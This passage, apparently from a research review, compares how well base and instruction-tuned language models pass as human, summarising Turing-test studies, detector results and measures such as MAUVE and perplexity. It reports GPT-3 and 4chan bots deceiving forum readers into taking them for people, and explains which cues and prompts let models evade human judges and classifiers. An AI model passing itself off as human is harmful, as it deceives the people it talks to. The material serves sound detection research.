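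A judge in a Turing test also has an advantage over software that checks a finished essay because, as Schnell points out, the judge can choose each question in light of the previous answer. The judge can therefore steer towards topics that the model handles badly. Extra text also never makes the best possible judge less accurate. *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection* (2023) shows that if two sources differ at all, total variation distance (TV) approaches 1 exponentially fast as the number of independent samples from them grows.

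However, *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?* (2023) found that estimates of the total variation distance (TV) between human and AI text fell as models became more advanced. If TV is below 0.2, even the best possible detector, given one human text and one machine text, picks out the machine text less than 70% of the time. A judge in a three-party Turing test faces the same task, though a longer conversation gives the judge more chances to find a difference.

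Real judges are also far from this ideal. They don't know either distribution, many have only five minutes, and some in Jones and Bergen's 2024 study mistook even ELIZA for a person. A slip counts against the model only if the judge notices it and thinks no person would have written it. People ramble and misread questions too, and a judge who expects chatbots to be polished might take a confused reply from Owen as a sign that he is human.

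## What tests with human judges have shown

Nobody appears to have published a live Turing test with a base model as the witness. People have read a base model's articles, asked it questions and come across its posts on a forum without knowing a model wrote them. The live tests of modern language models have used instruction-tuned ones. These tests offer indirect evidence about base models by showing what judges look for and how much more likely an assistant is to pass as human when it drops its usual manner.

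### Reading GPT-3's articles

In 2020, OpenAI introduced GPT-3, a base model with 175 billion parameters. The paper that presented it, *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, tested whether people could tell its news articles from real ones. The researchers took the titles and subtitles of 25 articles from the website newser.com and had GPT-3 write about 200 words to go with each. Around 80 people in the United States then read each title with either the real article or GPT-3's, and said whether they thought a person or a model had written it. Excluding answers of "I don't know", they were right 52% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. Other groups, who judged smaller models, were right 76% of the time about the smallest, which had 125 million parameters, and 86% of the time about a deliberately bad one.

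Some of GPT-3's articles contained visible mistakes. In one, a television host tells the actor Joaquin Phoenix "you can change your mind" three times in a row, which looks like the start of a loop. This article was the easiest for readers to identify as machine-written, yet only 61% of their verdicts on it were right. The hardest was about a split in the United Methodist Church, and only 12% of verdicts on it were right.

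When the researchers repeated the test with articles of about 500 words, accuracy was still 52%. Longer articles should have been easier to judge, since extra text never makes the best possible judge less accurate. The researchers suggested that repetition, non sequiturs and unusual phrasing are often too subtle for readers to notice.

In *All That's 'Human' Is Not Gold* (2021), untrained readers couldn't tell GPT-3's text from human text in three domains, and they judged mostly by surface features. The researchers tried three ways of training readers, but none significantly improved accuracy across all three domains.

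In *Can Humans Tell?*, Loth, Kappes and Pahl (2026) collected 2,318 judgments of news articles from 1,054 people, who also couldn't reliably tell machine text from human text. This held for all six models in the study, including ones with only 7 billion parameters. If people can't detect the output of models that small, a news article is probably too easy a test. News has an impersonal style, and the reader can't ask the writer anything.

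The researchers also helped GPT-3 produce proper news articles by putting three real ones before each title. When the prompt was only a possible first sentence of a news story, the model often treated it as a tweet and wrote replies to it.

### Asking GPT-3 nonsense questions

In *Giving GPT-3 a Turing Test*, Lacker (2020) gave GPT-3 a prompt containing five factual questions with correct answers, such as who was president of the United States in 1955, and then added new questions. GPT-3 answered that its favourite animal was a dog, and it correctly named the player Capablanca beat to become world chess champion. It also answered that a pencil is heavier than a toaster, that a blade of grass has one eye and that Queen Elizabeth I was president of the United States in 1600. When asked how many bonks are in a quoit, it answered three. Lacker advised judges to ask some nonsense questions and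 see whether the witness reacts as a person would.

Nick Cammarata, who worked at OpenAI, replied that the prompt was at fault, because the model was only continuing a text in which somebody answers every question. He changed the introduction to describe a conversation with a brilliant AI that responds to nonsense with "yo be real", and added two examples. *Teaching GPT-3 to Identify Nonsense* reports a larger trial with more examples in the prompt, in which GPT-3 objected to 14 of 15 nonsense questions. It missed the question of how to calculate the volume of a square, which people also get wrong.

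But GPT-3 also gave the same response to 7 of 36 sensible questions, most of which it had no way of answering, such as what the questioner had in a pocket. Small details of the prompt also mattered. At first GPT-3 rejected a question about how a computer hard drive works, apparently because both sample questions beginning with "how" were nonsense. Adding two sensible "how" questions to the prompt fixed that. GPT-3 still rejected a question about why Hawaii has so many rainbows, and one of the nonsense examples had mentioned both. Davis (2022) suspected that a similar prompt led GPT-3 to separate ordinary questions from unusual ones rather than sense from nonsense.

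Lacker's prompt set up a quiz and Cammarata's described an AI, so neither asked GPT-3 to be a person in a chat. If Ruth asked her friend Owen in a chat how many eyes a blade of grass has, his most likely reply would be something like "you what", and a base model with a good transcript prompt might well produce it. Lacker's questions therefore show how a judge could catch a base model whose prompt hasn't prepared it for odd questions, and a judge can always ask questions that the prompt's writer didn't anticipate.

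### GPT-3 on Reddit

In the autumn of 2020, a GPT-3 bot called thegentlemetre spent more than a week answering questions on AskReddit, a section of Reddit with over 30 million users. According to The Independent's *Bot posing as human fooled people on Reddit for an entire week*, some of its posts received hundreds of upvotes and nobody realised it was a bot in all that time. Gizmodo, however, reported that many people replied to the bot as if it were human, but plenty of others called it out.

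The bot was discovered because it posted so much. It produced about a post a minute, according to The Next Web's *Someone let a GPT-3 bot loose on Reddit* (2020), and its long answers sometimes appeared within a minute of the question. Philip Winston, a software engineer, saw a post asking how one user could write so much so quickly, and recognised GPT-3's style. The answers also tended to be six paragraphs long, the maximum for Philosopher AI, the GPT-3 app that the bot's operator had secretly connected to it.

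A program can easily slow down and write less, so neither clue would help a judge in a proper test. Some answers were also odd. One, to a question about keeping up with the Joneses, began "There is no such thing as Jones, there are only humans." Readers of a busy forum can scroll past a remark like that, but a judge talking one-on-one with Owen would probably ask what he meant.

Something similar happened on 4chan, an anonymous forum known for abusive language. Fortune (2022) reports that Yannic Kilcher trained a bot on posts from the forum and that it fooled many readers. Nine more of his bots then made 15,000 posts in 24 hours. A model trained on a community's own posts has an advantage there, but the readers weren't trying to identify a machine, and nobody measured how accurately they could have done so.

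### The three-party test

In the live test with the best-known result, judges picked GPT-4.5 as the human more often than they picked the real human witnesses. Jones and Bergen reported it in *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (2026; preprint 2025). Each judge saw two chats on a split screen, one with a person and one with a model. After five minutes, the judge chose which one they thought was human, rated their confidence and gave reasons. The first experiment had 126 participants, all undergraduates at UC San Diego, and the second had 158 people recruited online. Participants were randomly assigned to be judges or human witnesses.

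The researchers gave the models one of two prompts. One told the model only that it was taking part in a Turing test. The other, the persona prompt, also told it to play an introverted young person who knew internet culture and used slang. A later experiment with 205 new participants used fifteen-minute conversations instead of five-minute ones and added GPT-5. *Modern AI is often judged to be more human than actual humans* (Dolan, 2026) gives the pass rates for all three experiments.

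| Machine witness | Five minutes | Fifteen minutes |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5, persona prompt | 73% | not tested |
| GPT-5, persona prompt | not tested | 59% |
| Llama-3.1-405B, persona prompt | 56% | 56% |
| Llama-3.1-405B, no persona | 38% | not tested |
| GPT-4.5, no persona | 36% | not tested |
| ELIZA | 23% | 17% |
| GPT-4o | 21% | not tested |

The persona raised the rate at which judges took GPT-4.5 for human by 37 percentage points, and Llama by 18. Without it, the two models did about equally badly, and judges identified them as AI more than 60% of the time. Bergen's explanation is that the models can appear humanlike but are less able to work out for themselves how to do so.

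Meta released Llama-3.1-405B in base and instruction-tuned versions. The witness was almost certainly the instruction-tuned version, because Jones and Bergen controlled it with instructions, which a base model would have treated as text to continue. So this wasn't the base-model test that the commenter on LessWrong had suggested running with Llama 3.1.

Most judges made small talk, asking about the witness's day, opinions and feelings. They tended to pick as the human a witness who made small typos, didn't know things or answered directly without sounding formal. The students did slightly better than the people recruited online, perhaps because they had more in common with the human witnesses, such as knowledge of the campus, and could ask questions a stranger couldn't answer. A base model would have the same trouble with those questions, because a favourite lunch place that Owen invents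 may not exist.

Tripling the time made no difference to Llama's pass rate. This is the best evidence so far that an instruction-tuned model can keep up a persona beyond the first few minutes.

### ELIZA as a baseline

Jones and Bergen included ELIZA to check that the judges were paying attention, since judges who never read the answers would pick any machine as the human half the time. ELIZA has no knowledge of any subject. It looks for patterns in what the judge types and answers with a stock phrase or a rearrangement of the judge's words. Lacker quotes it answering a question about the president in 1801 with "What answer would please you the most?"

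Even so, in their 2023 study ELIZA passed in 22% of two-party games, slightly ahead of GPT-3.5 at 20%. GPT-3.5 was far more capable, but it wrote like an assistant. ELIZA has none of an assistant's habits, and a judge looking for them may conclude that such a strange and unhelpful witness must be a person. Lacking an assistant's manner therefore helps even a program that can't hold a conversation, but only a little, since people passed in 66% of games in the same study.

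GPT-4o's pass rate depended heavily on the set-up. In the three-party test, judges picked it as the human only 21% of the time, less often than they picked ELIZA. *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test* reports a two-party test in which GPT-4o, with a different prompt, passed in 77% of games and people passed in 71%. By the formula for two-party games, the judges were correct in about 47% of games.

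### When judges did catch the machine

Temtsin, Proudfoot and colleagues (2025) got the opposite result with GPT-4-Turbo in *The Imitation Game According To Turing*. They ran a three-party test with no time limit at the University of Canterbury in New Zealand, and excluded students of computer science and philosophy because Turing said the judges shouldn't be experts on machines. All but one of the 37 judges identified the computer. With so few games the estimate is rough, but the upper end of the 95% confidence interval for the model's pass rate is still only about 14%.

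The researchers also ran Turing's original game with a man and a woman, and the judges were right in 16 of 37 games (43%). GPT-4-Turbo clearly failed by Turing's own standard.

Temtsin and colleagues attribute much of the difference from earlier studies to time. Their games against the computer lasted 14 minutes on average, and they argue that a five-minute limit stops judges from looking further. However, they found no significant link between the length of a game and whether the judge was right. Only one judge was wrong in the games against the computer, so a link there would have been very hard to detect. The later fifteen-minute experiment is stronger evidence against their explanation, because Llama still passed 56% of the time even though judges had slightly longer than the 14-minute average. Time may still play some part, since a fixed limit isn't quite the same as letting judges continue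 until they feel sure.

The prompt seems a more likely cause. It described GPT-4-Turbo as a student who shouldn't act like an assistant, but also included instructions to "answer in formal language" and make frequent grammatical errors. Formality was one reason Jones and Bergen's judges became suspicious, and formal sentences with mistakes are odd. The two studies also used different models, so comparing them can't establish whether the prompt was the cause.

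Wu, Wu and Zhao (2024), in *X-TURING*, tested longer conversations. They gave each model 100 turns of a real person's chat history and told it to carry on in that person's style. Another person then chatted on the same topic with the model and with the real person. The judges were 236 volunteers who hadn't taken part in the chats. They read the two conversations and had to say which one was with the machine.

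After three turns, GPT-4 had a pass rate of 51.9% and Claude 3 Sonnet 51.8%. After ten turns, the rates were 38.9% and 32.1%. In a test labelled 110 turns, they were 13.3% and 7.1%, but only the last ten of those turns were a real conversation. The model had written the first 100 by itself, playing both speakers.

The judges read ten turns in both cases, so the drop from 38.9% to 13.3% can't be due to their having more to read. The model drifted, writing less like a person after a long stretch of its own output. Base models drift too, but here much of the drift was towards the habits of an assistant. When the speakers strictly took turns, Claude's messages were 2.1 words longer than the real person's at the start and 16.9 words longer by the end. GPT-4 increasingly echoed and agreed with what the other speaker said. Judges found the long messages of a third model, Qwen-110B, mechanical, and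 its emojis often repeated what the words already said.

A base model that drifted would have less of this manner to fall back into, though it might lose track of the speaker instead.

### Which cues give machines away

Judges' explanations are a poor guide to what separates people from machines, because the judges are often wrong. In *HAL*, Hasan, Zhao and Hoque (2026) looked for better cues in Jones and Bergen's transcripts. From 1,116 games, they kept the 557 in which both conversations had at least 50 words. The human judges had been right in 54.58% of those games.

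Hasan and colleagues had GPT-5 read both conversations from each game, guess which witness was human and give its reasons. It was right 64.81% of the time. They condensed its 2,735 reasons into 32 statements, such as "Uses lowercase texting style", and had GPT-5 rate every witness on each statement from 1 to 5. They then used logistic regression, a standard method for predicting a yes-or-no outcome, to weight each statement by how well it helped identify the humans, and kept the 16 statements with the largest weights.

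The table lists 12 of those. A weight w means that one extra point on the scale multiplies the odds that the witness is human by e^w, if the other ratings stay the same. A factor above 1 suggests a person, and one below 1 suggests a machine. Hasan and colleagues didn't sort the cues by cause, so the last column is an interpretation.

| What the witness does | Factor per point | Probable reason machines differ |
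|---|---|---|
| Keeps replies short and doesn't over-explain | 3.9 | Assistant habit |
| Makes typos and punctuates unevenly | 2.0 | Assistant habit |
| Writes in lowercase | 1.6 | Assistant habit |
| Uses natural, idiomatic phrasing | 0.5 | Assistant habit |
| Asks fitting follow-up questions | 0.7 | Assistant habit |
| Refers to niche culture | 0.6 | Overplayed persona |
| Jokes playfully | 0.7 | Overplayed persona |
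| Uses emojis and drawn-out words | 0.8 | Overplayed persona |
| Uses slang and abbreviations | 0.8 | Overplayed persona |
| Gives simple personal reasons for choices | 1.4 | Other fault |
| Builds on what the judge said | 1.4 | Other fault |
| Admits not knowing something | 1.1 | Other fault |

Length is the most important cue. A witness who scores two points higher for brevity has nearly 16 times the odds of being human. Developers and raters usually want an assistant to give long explanations, use good grammar and ask polite follow-up questions. These habits account for five of the 12 cues, including the three with the largest weights.

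More surprisingly, slang, jokes and emojis counted as signs of a machine, though plenty of people text like that. The persona prompt probably explains this. It described someone who used slang and knew internet culture, and the models seem to have shown these traits more strongly than the real people did. An instruction-tuned model follows a persona prompt as an instruction, whereas a base model continuing Owen's side of a chat has no such instruction and should use slang about as often as the transcript suggests.

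The remaining cues are less encouraging for a base model. It could easily fail to build on what the judge has just said, and it has no single, settled life to draw Owen's reasons from. Some of these weights may partly reflect ELIZA, another of the machine witnesses, which is bad at following a conversation. Hasan and colleagues warn that the weights aren't a universal measure of human-likeness. The list also can't include faults that only a base model would have, because no base model took part.

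GPT-5 found these cues in the transcripts, so the judges could have used them. The judges were less than 55% accurate, which suggests that they missed many of the cues.

Hasan and colleagues then used the weighted score as a reward. They trained seven instruction-tuned models by direct preference optimisation to prefer higher-scoring dialogues, and asked people to chat with two models side by side and say which felt more human. People more often chose a model trained this way. Post-training therefore doesn't have to make a model sound less human. It usually does because developers reward other qualities, but a company could train a convincing Owen if it wanted to.

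### What the persona effect means for a base model

GPT-4.5 had the same parameters with and without the persona, so the 37-point difference can't come from a difference in knowledge or ability. When the model had no persona, judges were reacting largely to a manner that it could drop when told to. A base model has less of that manner from the start, so with a good transcript prompt, judges would probably find it harder to spot by the cues that exposed GPT-4.5 without a persona.

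The persona prompt removed the assistant's manner, but it also gave the model a character who is easy to play. An introverted young person can give short, vague answers without seeming odd, and short answers give a judge less evidence. A base model playing someone talkative would lose this advantage, even if its style were perfect. We can't tell from Jones and Bergen's figures how much of the 37 points came from the easy character and how much from the change of manner.

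A base model would have to get such a character from earlier messages in the transcript, in which Owen is already brief and a bit shy. *X-TURING* gives a rough idea of how much such messages help, though its models were instruction-tuned. When Wu and colleagues increased the chat history from 10 turns to 100, GPT-4's ten-turn pass rate rose from 33.4% to 38.9%. The gain might be larger for a base model, but nobody seems to have measured it with human judges.

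The live tests also leave open whether a base model would stay in character long enough for a more natural style to help it. The prompted assistants did so for five or fifteen minutes, and some of that consistency may come from the same post-training that gives them their recognisable style. A base model could sound more natural than GPT-4.5 for four minutes and then answer as Ruth, so its pass rate could be higher or lower than a prompted assistant's. Llama-3.1-405B would be a good model to try, since its base version is public and a persona-prompted version has already scored 56% in two separate experiments.

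## How base and instruction-tuned models compare with human text

Since no base model has faced live judges, the closest evidence comes from comparing what models and people write at the same point in a conversation. Kang and colleagues made this comparison using seven pairs of base and instruction-tuned models from the Llama, Mistral and Qwen families, with between 7 and 24 billion parameters. They cut real conversations off just before one person's turn, and each model wrote that turn eight times. Both kinds of model received the same transcript, but the instruction-tuned models also received an instruction to continue it as the user.

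The conversations came from five public collections. One contains Reddit threads. Two others, WildChat and LMSYS-Chat, contain people's conversations with chatbots, and the models had to write the person's side. In MultiWOZ and DialOp, one person helps another with a task such as booking a restaurant or planning a trip. The researchers used 1,024 cut-off points from each of the first three collections, 807 from MultiWOZ and 306 from DialOp.

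### Perplexity on people's replies

If a model wrote exactly as people do, its perplexity (roughly, the number of plausible choices per token) would be the same on human replies as on its own. These are the results for three of the pairs on Reddit.

| Model | People's replies | The model's own replies |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral-Small-24B, base | 10.7 | 17.2 |
| Mistral-Small-24B, instruction-tuned | 13.4 | 10.4 |
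| Qwen2.5-14B, base | 12.9 | 16.5 |
| Qwen2.5-14B, instruction-tuned | 32.2 | 2.8 |
| Qwen3-14B, base | 13.3 | 21.2 |
| Qwen3-14B, after post-training | 86.0 | 3.3 |

After post-training, Qwen3-14B's perplexity, roughly the number of plausible choices per token, is about 3 on its own replies and 86 on people's, so people often write things that it almost never would. The base models' perplexity in the table is 1.3 to 1.6 times as high on their own replies as on people's, and the ratio reaches 2.5 on WildChat, so Kang and colleagues are generous in describing them as close to parity. Unlike assistants, base models write less predictably than people, which fits the upward drift in entropy that Cao and colleagues found.

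Even if a model had the same perplexity on human text as on its own, the two kinds of text could still differ. Suppose 90% of people ask for tea and 10% for coffee, while a model gives each answer a probability of 50%. Its perplexity is 2 on both people's answers and its own, but it generates "coffee" five times as often as people do.

The first column of figures is better evidence, because a model with lower perplexity on people's replies diverges less from the way people write. Kang and colleagues give full results for six of the seven pairs, and in all six the base model had the lower perplexity on all five collections.

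That seems to contradict Naous and colleagues, who found that base models predicted people's messages worse than instruction-tuned ones did. Both teams used WildChat. With no description of what the user wanted, Naous and colleagues measured a perplexity of 98 for the base version of Llama 3 8B, while Kang and colleagues measured 4.3 for the base version of Llama 3.1 8B. The models are too similar to differ that much, so most of the gap must come from the set-up. The prompt formats differed, and Kang and colleagues also left out opening messages, which are hard to predict because nothing comes before them. Kang and colleagues' result is the better guide to a chat like Ruth and Owen's, where the model always has some transcript to continue.

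### Comparing whole collections of replies

Perplexity is calculated one token at a time. MAUVE, the second measure, compares a collection of model replies with a collection of human ones and gives a score between 0 and 1. First, an embedding model turns each reply into a list of numbers, with similar lists for replies that have similar meanings. Software then sorts the replies into groups and counts the human and model replies in each.

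P stands for the human proportions and Q for the model's. For each λ between 0 and 1, the software forms the blend R = λP + (1 − λ)Q and computes two divergences. KL(P‖R) is large if people often give kinds of reply that the model rarely gives, and KL(Q‖R) is large in the reverse case. The software converts each divergence to exp(−c × KL), where c is a constant, so that zero divergence becomes 1. Plotting one result against the other for every λ gives a curve, and MAUVE is the area under it. A model that always answers "good thanks, you?" leaves the "knackered" group empty and gets a low score.

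In each cell below, the base model's score comes first and the score after post-training second.

| Pair | Reddit | WildChat | LMSYS-Chat | MultiWOZ | DialOp |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-Small-24B | 0.97 / 0.90 | 0.97 / 0.62 | 0.95 / 0.70 | 0.67 / 0.67 | 0.59 / 0.49 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.97 / 0.77 | 0.97 / 0.50 | 0.95 / 0.60 | 0.71 / 0.75 | 0.56 / 0.40 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.96 / 0.78 | 0.97 / 0.87 | 0.95 / 0.83 | 0.71 / 0.51 | 0.64 / 0.08 |
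| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.97 / 0.69 | 0.86 / 0.78 | 0.82 / 0.76 | 0.62 / 0.35 | 0.46 / 0.39 |

Kang and colleagues emphasise their larger base models' scores of 0.95 to 0.97 on Reddit and the two sets of chatbot logs. On these datasets, base models score far higher than their post-trained versions. On the two collections of task-oriented dialogue, the base models' scores fall to between 0.46 and 0.71, and on MultiWOZ the instruction-tuned Qwen2.5 models score slightly higher. A base model that writes convincing Reddit comments may therefore be much less convincing when the speaker is trying to complete a task.

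In the tandem system, an instruction-tuned model picks one of the base model's candidate replies. On MultiWOZ, this raised Mistral's score from 0.67 to 0.87 but lowered Qwen3's from 0.71 to 0.40. On the other three collections with results for both models, the tandem scores were close to those of the base models alone.

### Variety, and what people hold back

Kang and colleagues measured variety by comparing each model's eight replies to the same conversation. One of their measures, the Vendi score, estimates how many distinct replies a set contains. It ranges from 1, when all eight replies are identical, to 8, when they have nothing in common. Base models scored between 6.2 and 6.5 on Reddit conversations. The Llama, Mistral and Qwen2.5 assistants scored between 4.1 and 5.1, and the post-trained Qwen3 models scored about 3.4.

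The real gap is probably wider, because the researchers removed exact duplicates before scoring, which favors models that repeat themselves. But there is no human score for comparison, since only one person wrote the real reply at each point, and some of the base models' variety could be nonsense.

The researchers also compared what each turn does in a conversation, such as greeting, giving information, making a request or saying thanks. They used a classifier to label the turns in MultiWOZ, then measured how far the models' frequencies of these acts were from the human ones, with zero meaning a perfect match. For sequences of three turns, the distance ranged from 0.33 to 0.35 for the base models and from 0.31 to 0.41 for the post-trained models. Post-training increased the distance for Llama, Mistral and Qwen3 but reduced it slightly for both sizes of Qwen2.5. For single turns, the post-trained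 Qwen3-8B was also closer to the human frequencies than its base version (0.14 against 0.19).

This supports base models less strongly than the other measures do. When the researchers split the human dialogues randomly in two, the halves resembled each other more than any model resembled people.

The speakers differed more in when they mentioned what they wanted. In DialOp, each user has a private list of wishes for a trip. In one dialogue, the list included outdoor seating because of COVID, and the assistant opened by asking how the user was doing. The real person said they were fine and thanked the assistant, and the base model replied in almost the same way. The instruction-tuned model said it was good, then added that it was in town for the day and wanted recommendations for COVID-friendly places with outdoor seating.

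On average, instruction-tuned models expressed three to seven times as many of their wishes per message as people or base models did. The count somewhat exaggerates the gap, because another language model did the counting and instruction-tuned models tended to copy the exact wording of the list, which makes a wish easier to spot. Still, any witness with a persona prompt can have this problem. If the prompt says that Owen is a nurse who wants to borrow Ruth's car, an instruction-tuned model may mention both the job and the car in reply to "hello".

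### A classifier that catches base models too

Pagan, Törnberg and colleagues (2025) reached a conclusion less favorable to the models in *Computational Turing Test Reveals Systematic Differences Between Human and AI Language*. They had nine models write one-sentence replies to posts on X, Bluesky and Reddit, each in the style of a particular user. They then trained a classifier based on BERT, a small language model, to distinguish human replies from machine ones, and tested it on replies that weren't in its training data. A score of 50% would mean the classifier was guessing.

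Four of the nine models were base models: Llama 3.1 in two sizes, Mistral 7B and Apertus 8B. When the prompt included a description of the user, the classifier was at least 85% accurate for every model on every platform. Base models were generally the hardest to detect. The researchers then added more to the prompt in steps.

| Step | Effect on the classifier's accuracy |
|---|---|
| Describe the user's interests and style | Little change, sometimes a slight rise |
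| Add ten of the user's earlier replies | Falls by about 2–6% |
| Add related posts by the same user | Falls by a further 2–10% |
| Fine-tune the model on the training replies | Mixed, with large rises for some base models |

Even in the best set-up for each base model, the classifier was right about 75% to 85% of the time. Pagan and colleagues also had each model write 20 candidates and used a second classifier to choose the one that looked most human. This usually lowered the first classifier's accuracy by another 5 to 10 percentage points, but not to 50% for any model. Llama 3.1 with 70 billion parameters did no better than the version with 8 billion.

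Emotional tone was one of the most persistent clues. Software scores for abusiveness and the use of positive and negative emotion words both helped to separate human from machine replies on all three platforms. Better prompts fixed many of the other differences, such as the number of hashtags and emojis, and average word length then became the most useful clue.

A model could also sound human without saying what the person had said. The researchers picked the candidate reply closest in meaning to the real one and, separately, the candidate that looked most human. The two picks matched only 5% to 10% of the time, and chance alone would give 5%. This mismatch matters less in a Turing test, because the judge doesn't know what the real Owen would have answered.

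Describing the user didn't help in Pagan and colleagues' tests, but a persona prompt raised GPT-4.5's pass rate by 37 percentage points in Jones and Bergen's. The persona worked because it removed the assistant's manner that Jones and Bergen's judges were looking for. Pagan and colleagues trained their classifier on each model's replies, so it could learn another clue when one disappeared. Their descriptions also covered a user's interests and typical topics, which are little help in phrasing a particular reply. Binz and colleagues found something similar in psychology experiments, where telling a model a participant's age, education and questionnaire answers barely changed how well it predicted that person's choices.

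### How both results can hold

By the formula for the best possible judge, 80% accuracy on an even mixture of human and machine replies requires a total variation distance of at least 0.6. On similar material, base models score 0.97 out of 1 on MAUVE for similarity to human text. These results are compatible because MAUVE ignores most of the information a classifier can use.

Suppose a model's replies were identical to people's, except that the model always ended with a full stop and people never did. Each reply would have nearly the same embedding as its human counterpart, so MAUVE would be close to 1, but a classifier could tell the two apart every time. The grouping step hides further differences, because the software treats all replies within a group as the same. In its automatic setting, it sorts 1,024 human replies and 1,024 model replies into about 100 groups.

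MAUVE scores also don't depend on the conversation that each reply answers. Shuffling a model's replies so that every one answered the wrong person wouldn't change the score. In an example from Kang and colleagues, a user has just asked a chatbot whether it is ChatGPT 4. The user next asked what version it was, whereas the base version of Mistral-Small-24B wrote "How can we make you the me?" A judge would remember a reply like this, even though it barely affects a score based on a thousand replies.

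Embeddings also typically capture what someone says and ignore the emotion in it, so Kang and colleagues themselves advise against using them to tell real people from simulated ones. Emotion gave Pagan and colleagues' classifier some of its best evidence.

The classifier has the opposite bias because it can use any difference, including ones the experiment created. Pagan and colleagues asked the models for one sentence, a limit the real users didn't have, and word count was an important clue on Bluesky and Reddit. The people and the models also replied to different posts.

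The prompts probably also explain some of the disagreement. Kang and colleagues gave base models a natural thread that ended where the next user would write. Pagan and colleagues' starting prompt asked for a concise reply to a single message, which suits an instruction-tuned model better. Detection fell when they added real replies and related posts, which made the prompt more like the text that base models continue well. Pagan and colleagues also sampled at temperature 0.8, which makes a model's wording more predictable than its training text.

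Model size is a less likely explanation. Kang and colleagues' base models with 7 or 8 billion parameters scored about 0.96 on Reddit, the same as the larger ones, and size didn't help in the classifier study either.

Anand and colleagues found that GPTZero, an off-the-shelf detector, flagged 84.5% of post-trained continuations but only 2.9% of base ones. Pangram gave similar results. A classifier trained on a base model's own replies can detect text that GPTZero misses, because it learns patterns specific to that model.

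In both studies, base models are usually closer to people than their instruction-tuned versions are. The studies differ on how close, and the classifier is better evidence on this point because a high MAUVE score can't rule out a difference that a classifier has found. Kang and colleagues accept that simulated replies are still "some distance" from being statistically indistinguishable from human ones. Nobody seems to have trained a classifier like Pagan and colleagues' on replies to plain transcript prompts. Doing so would show how much of the 75% to 85% comes from the prompts.

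### Grammar and style

Larger base models may do better than these, at least in long passages of English. Milička, Marklová and Cvrček (2025), in *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts*, gave models the first 500 words of contemporary British texts and compared each continuation with the real one. They scored both on six dimensions of style, such as how narrative a text is, and used the difference between two halves of the same human text as a baseline. Of the 16 models, the base version of Llama-3.1-405B came closest to the human texts, with an average shift in style about as large as the baseline. The instruction-tuned version of the same model failed completely on some texts.

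Most models shifted from an informal, interactive ("involved") style towards an informational one, which would be a handicap in a chat. Many also named things explicitly where people relied on the situation to make their meaning clear. The old base model davinci-002 did well on this second dimension, perhaps because its training data included no text from earlier chatbots. Changing the temperature from 0 to 1 had no systematic effect on style.

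The result doesn't carry over to Czech, in which most base models repeated fragments or switched to English. Milička and colleagues concluded that no properly working base model existed for the language. A judge who chatted with Owen in Czech would realize almost at once that he wasn't human.

Anand and colleagues compared styles by searching 3.5 terabytes of mostly pre-2023 text for exact matches. Starting from each word in a passage, they found the longest run of words that also appeared in the comparison text, then averaged the lengths. For news articles, the average was 11.7 words for people, 7.8 for base models and 5.3 for post-trained models. The order was the same for fiction, essays, opinion pieces and scientific abstracts. Some of the human passages came from the same sources as the comparison text, which probably inflates the human averages but doesn't affect the gap between base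 and post-trained models.

In conversation, people also tend to reuse each other's grammatical structures. Eberstadt (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Models Locally Produce More Syntactic Overlap*, measured this in eight pairs of base and instruction-tuned models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. The conversations came from DailyDialog, a collection of short English dialogues from language-learning websites. From the sixth turn on, a model's replies replaced one speaker's. A parser broke each turn into grammatical rules, such as "a sentence is a noun phrase followed by a verb phrase", and Eberstadt counted how many of the rules in one turn reappeared in the reply.

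Base models reused 14% to 17% of the rules, and instruction-tuned models reused 19% to 26%. Four of the base models reused rules at rates statistically indistinguishable from those of the people they replaced, and the other four reused slightly more. All eight instruction-tuned models reused clearly more than people did.

However, a reply that uses more grammar rules has more chances to overlap with the previous turn. When Eberstadt held the number of rules in the reply constant, the order reversed. The odds of reusing a given rule were 2.0 to 2.5 times a person's for base models and at most 1.7 times for instruction-tuned models. So the base models seem to have ended up near the human level because two errors cancelled out. Their replies contained fewer different rules than people's, but were more likely to reuse those in the previous turn.

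All sixteen models' replies were also closer to the previous turn in vocabulary and meaning than people's replies were. People sometimes ignore a question and talk about something else, and even a base model may do that too rarely. Only the models' replies were capped at 40 tokens, which may have affected all of these comparisons.

The widest survey covers behaviour rather than conversation. Binz and colleagues turned hundreds of psychology experiments into text, with almost 26 million responses from 208,021 people, and measured how well models predicted each response. In nearly every pair of base and post-trained models, the post-trained one predicted worse. The average loss for instruction-tuned models was small, at 0.11 standard deviations, but it grew with each generation of Qwen, from 0.02 for Qwen2 to 0.04 for Qwen2.5, 0.13 for Qwen3 and 0.16 for Qwen3.5, while the base versions improved.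 If the same is true of chat, each new assistant will talk less like people than its own base model does, unless its developers train it to talk like them.

### Training a base model to play the user

Naous and colleagues fine-tuned their Llama models on the human side of 343,951 real conversations with ChatGPT. They trained one set from base checkpoints and another from instruction-tuned ones, on the same data, to test whether the starting point mattered. The results below are for the models with 8 billion parameters.

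| Measure | Started from base | Started from instruction-tuned | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pangram's estimate that a message is human | 80% | 57% | 90% |
| Variety of first messages | 94.6% | 89.0% | 94.0% |
| Words copied from the description of the user's goal | 2.7% | 8.9% | 1.7% |
| Accuracy in predicting when the user leaves (F1 score) | 63.5 | 57.0 | – |
| Sticks to the original question | 94.7% | 97.8% | – |

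The model trained from a base checkpoint was closer to people on every measure that had a human figure for comparison. Starting from an instruction-tuned checkpoint helped only with staying on task and in the user's role, and only by a few points. The larger model had lower perplexity on people's messages than the smaller one when training started from base checkpoints, but higher perplexity (27.3 against 18.5) when it started from instruction-tuned ones. A more thoroughly trained assistant may be harder to retrain for another role.

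Prompting a model to write like a human user worked poorly compared with training it to. Naous and colleagues had GPT-4o play the user and told it to avoid being wordy, spread its request over several messages and make the occasional typo. Pangram, an AI-text detector, still rated its messages as only 3% likely to be human. GPT-4o also hardly ever ended a conversation, while real users leave once they have what they want.

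The fine-tuned models are no longer base models, and the researchers still had to restrict their output in longer conversations. They blocked the 8-billion-parameter model from starting a message with "I", "You" or "Here" because it did so too often, and they discarded messages that repeated an earlier one word for word.

### What is missing from these comparisons

In Kang and colleagues' experiment, the model added one turn to a conversation written by real people or real chatbots, so an odd reply could not affect later turns. In a live chat, a reply like "How can we make you the me?" would stay in the transcript, and the model would have to continue from it. Eberstadt used conversations in which models wrote several turns, but the other speaker's lines were fixed in advance. Those lines responded to the original person's replies, so the speaker could not ask a model to explain an odd one.

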